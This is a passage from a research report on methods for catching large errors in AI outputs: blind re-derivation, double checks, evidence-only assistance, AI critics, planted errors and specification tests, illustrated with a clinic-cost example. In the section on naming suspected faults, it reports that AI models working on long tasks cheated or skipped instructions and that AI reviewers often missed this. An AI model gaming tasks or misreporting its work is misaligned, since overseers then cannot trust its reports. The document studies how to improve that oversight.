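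Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, compared double entry with visual checking, in which people check the typed data against the original. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once with no check. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which examined four drug trials, also describes double entry as far superior to visual checking or reading the data aloud. It adds that the advantage doesn't depend on the typist's skill or on whether a second person does the second entry.

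With double entry, the computer also flags a difference of one as reliably as a difference of a million. But it doesn't show which errors matter. In the four drug trials, correcting the typing errors had only a limited effect on the conclusions. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports disagreements in 0.02% to 2.12% of the fields at four research sites, and an error rate of zero after correction. That rate counts only differences between the two entries, so it excludes cases where both typists made the same error.

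Double entry also works only for copying. If the paper form has the wrong price for a visit, two careful typists will both enter the wrong price. Double entry is therefore good evidence that producing an answer again can work better than checking it by eye, but weak evidence that doing so will expose a false premise.

### Medicines, accounts and fingerprints

Many hospitals require an independent double check for high-risk medicines, in which two nurses separately work out the dose and compare results. Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested double checking in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. In the single-check group, 54% noticed a wrong vial, compared with everyone in the double-check group. Only 9% of the single-check group and 33% of the double-check group noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. The difference between 9% and 33% could be due to chance, but most nurses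 in both groups missed an error that they could find only by doing a calculation.

Evidence from real wards is weaker. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found too little good evidence to conclude that double checking reduces medication errors. One reason may be that the second check is rarely independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses in a children's hospital and found that almost all the required double checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse shared the answer or other information with the second. Studies of double checks may therefore be weak evidence of how well independent checks would work.

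Auditors use an independent expectation more explicitly. When they test a company's accounts by analysing trends and ratios, international auditing standards require them to develop an expectation of the recorded amount and decide how large a difference they will accept without investigating. For example, an auditor might multiply the number of employees by the average salary and compare the result with the wage bill. The reason for the rule is sound, since Kinney and Uecker (1982) found that a company's unaudited figures influenced the range auditors considered acceptable. Their experiment is evidence of anchoring, but it doesn't measure how many more false accounts auditors catch when they follow the rule.

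Forensic examiners have a similar reason to look at the evidence before they hear about the case. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier. The experts did not recognise the prints and were told that these came from a famous case of mistaken identification. Four no longer called their pair a match. In a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*, examiners first record what they see in the crime-scene print, then look at the suspect's print, and receive other information only as they need it. The experiment was tiny, and it is stronger evidence that context can change a judgement than that the procedure prevents mistakes.

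### AI graders that answer the question first

AI models that grade other models' answers have a similar weakness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 wrongly graded 14 of 20 answers to maths questions. Asking it to work through each problem while grading reduced the errors to six, but it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and then gave it that solution as a reference, it made only three mistakes.

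This is blind re-derivation by a machine. The comparison is unusually direct because the same model did the work both with and without seeing the other answer. But the test covered only 20 answers, and GPT-4 could solve these problems on its own.

A grader that can't solve the problem needs a correct answer from another source. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) found that AI graders agreed with human experts much less on questions the graders could not answer correctly themselves. Giving them a correct reference answer written by a person improved their grading. With good reference answers, a weaker model could even grade better than a stronger model that relied on its own answers. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) report a related result from security reviews of code, where checking a tool's claims in a separate step clearly helped one AI model resist false assurances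 but did not significantly help a second.

### When a first answer gives little protection

How much extra work blind re-derivation takes depends on the task. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists took no longer when they decided first, and Everett and colleagues' doctors took about a minute longer per case, which was not a significant difference. Both groups had to reach a diagnosis anyway, so recording it added little work. Someone reviewing a 50-page analysis would have to do much more. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) calls double data entry the gold standard, but it is laborious because it doubles the typing.

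A rough estimate takes less time than working out the full answer, but reviewers still have to decide when it is worth making. Suppose an estimate takes two minutes, one output in 100 contains a gross error, and the estimate exposes 80% of these errors. The reviewer would spend 200 minutes on every 100 outputs and catch an average of 0.8 gross errors, which is just over four hours per error caught. That time would be well spent on a health service's budget but not on routine emails.

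A bigger problem arises when the model is better at the task than the reviewer. In Xu and colleagues' full set of questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. When only one side was right, it was the model about three times out of four. A reviewer in this position who always trusted their own answer over the model's would introduce more errors than they removed.

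Such a reviewer can still compare premises, which often takes less skill than finding the answer. A manager who couldn't write a program can check whether it handles the customers named in the request. The size of a total may also be easier to judge than the method used to calculate it. But as with the subquestions about gardening, a reviewer can make a series of correct small checks without asking the main question.

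People may also defend a wrong first answer. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's assessment. That was about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate. They were also less likely than the AI-first group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. In the quiz tournaments, when one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When a reviewer's written estimate differs from the AI's answer, the reviewer should therefore try to explain the difference rather than insist on the estimate.

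Finally, two people can work separately and make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this with 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written independently from the same specification. They ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions almost never failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the tests. This was far more often than if their mistakes had been independent, because the programmers had trouble with the same difficult cases.

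A reviewer and an AI model can also misread an ambiguous request in the same way. If the manager had written only that each patient makes "three visits", both might assume three a year when the manager meant three a month. At £40 a visit for 2,000 patients, their totals would agree at about £240,000 a year, when the correct figure is £2,880,000, twelve times as much. The comparison also can't catch a mistake in the request itself. If the manager typed £40 for a visit that really costs £400, a reviewer who follows the request carefully will reject the correct total.

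## What other review methods help with large errors?

Reviewers who can't work out an answer themselves can still look for large errors. The most promising methods have them compare the output with something outside it, such as the original request, a source document or a test written in advance. Most of the evidence comes from tasks much smaller than reviewing a long report, and hardly any of it separates errors by size.

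### Evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant can show a reviewer relevant evidence but withhold its own conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with people who judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output, and one group had no help.

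The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. When the assistant's verdict was right, people without help were correct 71.3% of the time, and people who saw only the search results and quotations were correct 79.3% of the time. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw only the search results and quotations did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

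In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at the task with practice, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, now made them less accurate than having no help.

Checking evidence is slow, with people across all the groups judging about 14 sentences an hour. Jain and colleagues reduced the work by accepting the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was higher, so people had to judge only about 15% of the 1,918 sentences. When people had quotations to help them and a majority vote decided each sentence they judged, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But a reviewer who relies on this shortcut will never see a gross error that the AI is confident about.

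For the clinic note, the assistant could show the line of the request that gives £40 a visit next to the note's £400. The reviewer could then spot the error without knowing what a visit usually costs. Evidence from the web might be less useful, because some clinics probably do charge £400.

### Arguing against the answer

A reviewer who has already read the answer can't make a blind estimate, but can still list reasons why the answer might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried this on 60 car mechanics and dealers in Germany. An experimenter posing as a customer showed each expert a ten-year-old car and suggested it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. He asked half of them for reasons against that price before asking for their own estimate.

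Experts who gave no counterarguments estimated 3,563 marks on average after the high suggestion and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. One extra question prompted the other experts to give counterarguments, and their gap was 347 marks, about a third as large.

The method worked less well in their second experiment, in which students estimated the chances of two political events after seeing a high or low number they believed was random. Listing arguments moved their estimates in the direction they argued, but did not significantly shrink the gap between students who saw the high number and those who saw the low one. Arguing against an answer may therefore shift an estimate without removing the first number's influence. A reviewer who lists reasons why a correct £240,000 is too high could end up doubting it, and Mussweiler and colleagues accept that the method can distort an accurate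 judgement.

How easily a reviewer finds arguments against a figure may indicate how far off it is. The car experts gave an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price but only 1.33 against the low one, which was closer to what they thought the car was worth. A reviewer who is asked why £2,400,000 might be too high could divide it by 6,000 visits, get £400 per visit and look back at the request. But neither experiment asked people to accept or reject an answer, so the effect on catching errors is unknown.

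### Do AI critics find wrong premises?

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in work and describes them to a person. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recounts early experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2022, in which people who saw critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues reported that CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, did better than individual people. According to Jain and colleagues, however, people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

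Newer AI critics can find much more than local faults. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in research papers from eight fields and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. GPT-5.5 performed best when running inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a University of Chicago lab.

| Planted error | Share found by the best system |
|---|---|
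| Flawed experiment or analysis | 85.2% |
| False claim | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 70.0% |
| Local change to an equation or number | 47.3% |

OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, assumptions and claims, so it can compare each passage with much earlier ones. When GPT-5.5 instead read the whole paper at once, it found only 67% of the false claims and flawed experiments, but nearly as many of the local changes as with OpenAIReview. Some of the local changes may not have been real errors, though. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 of them valid, and altered numbers were among the main sources of doubtful cases.

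Other critics did much worse. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors. It used a far smaller model than GPT-5.5, and an error counted as found only if the final review listed it as a weakness. In some cases the system recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

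Omissions remain hard to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the best AI set-ups found only 25% to 37% of the information that researchers had deleted from clinical notes. In an earlier study, doctors who reviewed notes without the source document did about as well.

A critic also needs enough context. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer works significantly better when it can see all of a program's files instead of only the proposed change. Similarly, a critic that receives the clinic note without the request cannot determine that the price should be £40.

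Combining critics finds more errors but creates more reading. When Litvak pooled the comments of all eleven systems, they covered 93 of the 100 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best system alone. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. The leading models cost only about four cents per error caught, but paying a person to read all the comments would cost far more than the models. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

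### False alarms and borrowed opinions

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79% for its worst.

The AI reviewers' correct criticisms were also more significant, on average, than those of the best human reviewers. Kim and colleagues limited each AI to five criticisms per paper, which probably encouraged it to leave out trivial ones. The ratings cover only the criticisms that reviewers made, so they don't measure how many serious flaws the AI reviewers missed. Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the points that the human reviewers raised.

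Zubeldia and colleagues found that 30% of the leading systems' complaints about mathematics were false in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine-learning papers, compared with only 3% of their general complaints. When users of OpenAIReview disliked a comment, it was most often because the comment described a problem that wasn't there. Less often, the comment made a correct point that the user had dismissed, or a trivial one. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so their votes are weak evidence about the rest.

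Reviewers who use a model to look for errors can choose how much it reports. Trębacz explains that asking for every possible issue turns up more real ones but also more false alarms, while asking only for serious bugs turns up fewer of both. A reviewer mainly worried about large errors should start by asking only for serious bugs.

A critique can also anchor reviewers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a paper with the help of the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. That paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, but the result fits Tufano and colleagues' finding that programmers concentrated on the code an AI review had mentioned. Reviewers should probably check the work themselves before they read the critique.

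Reviewers should also confirm that the fault a critic describes is real, even if the critic's verdict is right. For one dataset, Recchia and colleagues had programmers examine GPT-4's arguments about whether 648 programs worked. All the arguments reached the right conclusion, but the programmers found problems in 323 of them. Someone who rejects a bad output for the wrong reason may correct a harmless detail and leave the large error in place.

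### Naming the suspected fault

Asking programmers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, and AI reviewers may need similar direction. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The researcher reports that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless they were told to look for it and given a description of the type.

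Sometimes they missed it even then, because they accepted the first model's account of its work. Reviews were also less critical in some cases where the model doing the work had written the reviewer's instructions. A person should therefore write those instructions, and tell the reviewer not to trust the existing description of the work. The researcher also found that a model that had skipped part of a task would typically admit it at once when asked whether it had completed the full instructions. Asking this takes almost no effort. All of these findings come from one person's experience, without a controlled comparison.

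Zubeldia and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, giving the same AI agent, Claude Code, either a one-sentence request for a review or detailed instructions on what to check. With the detailed instructions, detection rose from 28.8% to 61.0% on the astrophysics papers and from 34.4% to 73.3% on the machine-learning papers. The instructions covered many types of error and how to check for them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of naming one fault. GPT-5.5, which did well with the short request, gained less than one percentage point on the astrophysics papers.

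Requiring a reviewer to compare a manuscript with the papers it cites may work better than just allowing it. Claude Code could download the cited papers, but never did. Zubeldia and colleagues' system had to open them, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature.

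For the clinic note, "compare every price with the request" is a better instruction than "check this note". However, a reviewer can name only the faults they have thought of, so this method can miss others.

### Highlighting and planted errors

Software can also mark the passages most likely to be wrong. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024) describes an experiment by researchers at MIT and Accenture, which found that highlighting possible errors in AI-written text could make people's work more accurate without taking much longer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with tutors, by contrast, highlighting relevant words had no significant effect on overreliance.

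The errors that highlighting can expose depend on how the software chooses passages. A tool that compares the note with the request could mark the £400. A tool that marks only unusual wording or figures that don't add up would miss it, and the reviewer might then assume the unmarked price was correct. If the error is an omission, the tool has no passage to mark.

Planting test errors is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare errors. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows screeners whether they caught them. Wolfe and colleagues found supporting evidence in the laboratory in 2007, when short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards.

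A company could do the same with AI outputs. If ten of every 1,000 outputs contain a gross error, adding 40 outputs with planted gross errors would raise the share of faulty outputs from 1% to almost 5%, and reviewers would have 4% more outputs to check. The planted errors would have to be wrong premises and wrong questions, because typos would only give reviewers more practice at finding typos. Someone would also have to remove every planted error before anyone used the work.

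We can only guess whether this would keep reviewers of text alert, but planted errors can at least measure how well they are doing. In a study reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating, hardly more than the 17% they revised after a correct one. Some reviewers seem to notice a problem without acting on it, so a company that plants errors should record what people correct as well as what they flag.

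### Reviewing the specification instead

A reviewer can do part of the work before the output exists by writing tests that the output must pass. The tests are based on what the reviewer expects independently of the output, and a computer applies them the same way every time, however persuasive the output is.

Zietsman (2026) compared such tests with AI reviewers on short programs that each contained one planted bug. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, Claude found all of them without any tests. It did worse when a program broke a specialist rule that was not written in the code. One program swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry, and in all five reviews Claude called the swapped values correct. Another broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Four AI reviewers each examined it five times, and none found the bug.

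The tests caught every bug, but this was almost certain in advance because they targeted those exact bugs. We learn more from an accident in an early run, when comments in the programs stated the specialist rules and the AI reviewer simply compared the code with the comments. After Zietsman removed the comments, the reviewer missed one of the five bugs in every review, because it could compare the code with a rule but did not always know the rule.

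Suppose the clinic's manager had asked for a spreadsheet instead of a note. One test could enter 2,000 patients with three visits each at £40 a visit and check that the total is £240,000, which would catch the wrong price, the extra zero and the £244,000 total. Another could double the number of patients and check that the yearly cost doubles. A spreadsheet that calculated the building's set-up cost would probably fail this second test, even if nobody had worked out the right total. These tests take a few minutes to write, but tests for a large program can take much longer, and an AI model that misread the request may write tests with the same mistake.

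Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, so people don't have to check the steps. They still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts a list of names, but states only that the names in the result must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, and the proof would be valid. The programmer also has to state that the result must contain the same names as the original list.

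Both methods miss one kind of large error, a wrong specification. A proof that the clinic's total equals patients times visits times price would hold whether the price was £40 or £400. The reviewer has less to read, but a mistake in the specification's few lines can make everything else worthless.

### A layered procedure for a high-stakes output

When an output could do serious damage, reviewers can combine these methods so that each step compares the output with something different. The early steps have to come before the reviewer sees the answer.

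| Step | Error it should catch in the clinic example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the manager to confirm the price, the period and the question | A mistake or ambiguity in the request itself | Inference |
| 2. Write a rough answer and any tests before opening the note | The £2,400,000 total, whether from the £400 price or an extra zero | Trials of answering first, with modest and mixed results |
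| 3. Put each input in the note beside the matching line of the request | The £400 price | Inference, with some support from trials of evidence without a verdict |
| 4. State which question the note answers and what a full answer would need | The set-up cost, or a missing item | Inference |
| 5. Recalculate the figures and run the tests | The £244,000 total and the extra zero | Arithmetic |
| 6. List reasons why the main figure could be wrong | A £2,400,000 total that earlier steps let through | Two small experiments on estimates, not on review |
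| 7. Give a different AI model the request and the note, name the faults to look for, and ask for serious ones only | A wrong price or question that the reviewer missed | Planted-error studies of research papers |
| 8. Correct the spelling | The misspelling | Proofreading experiments |

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. Its value depends on whether the steps miss different errors. Steps that rely on the note's own description of its task may all miss the same errors, so steps 3, 4 and 7 go back to the manager's request.

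The full procedure would be excessive for a routine note. A reviewer with five minutes could do only steps 2 to 4, which for this example take one line of arithmetic and a rereading of the request. Without step 1, the reviewer would probably miss a mistake in the request itself.
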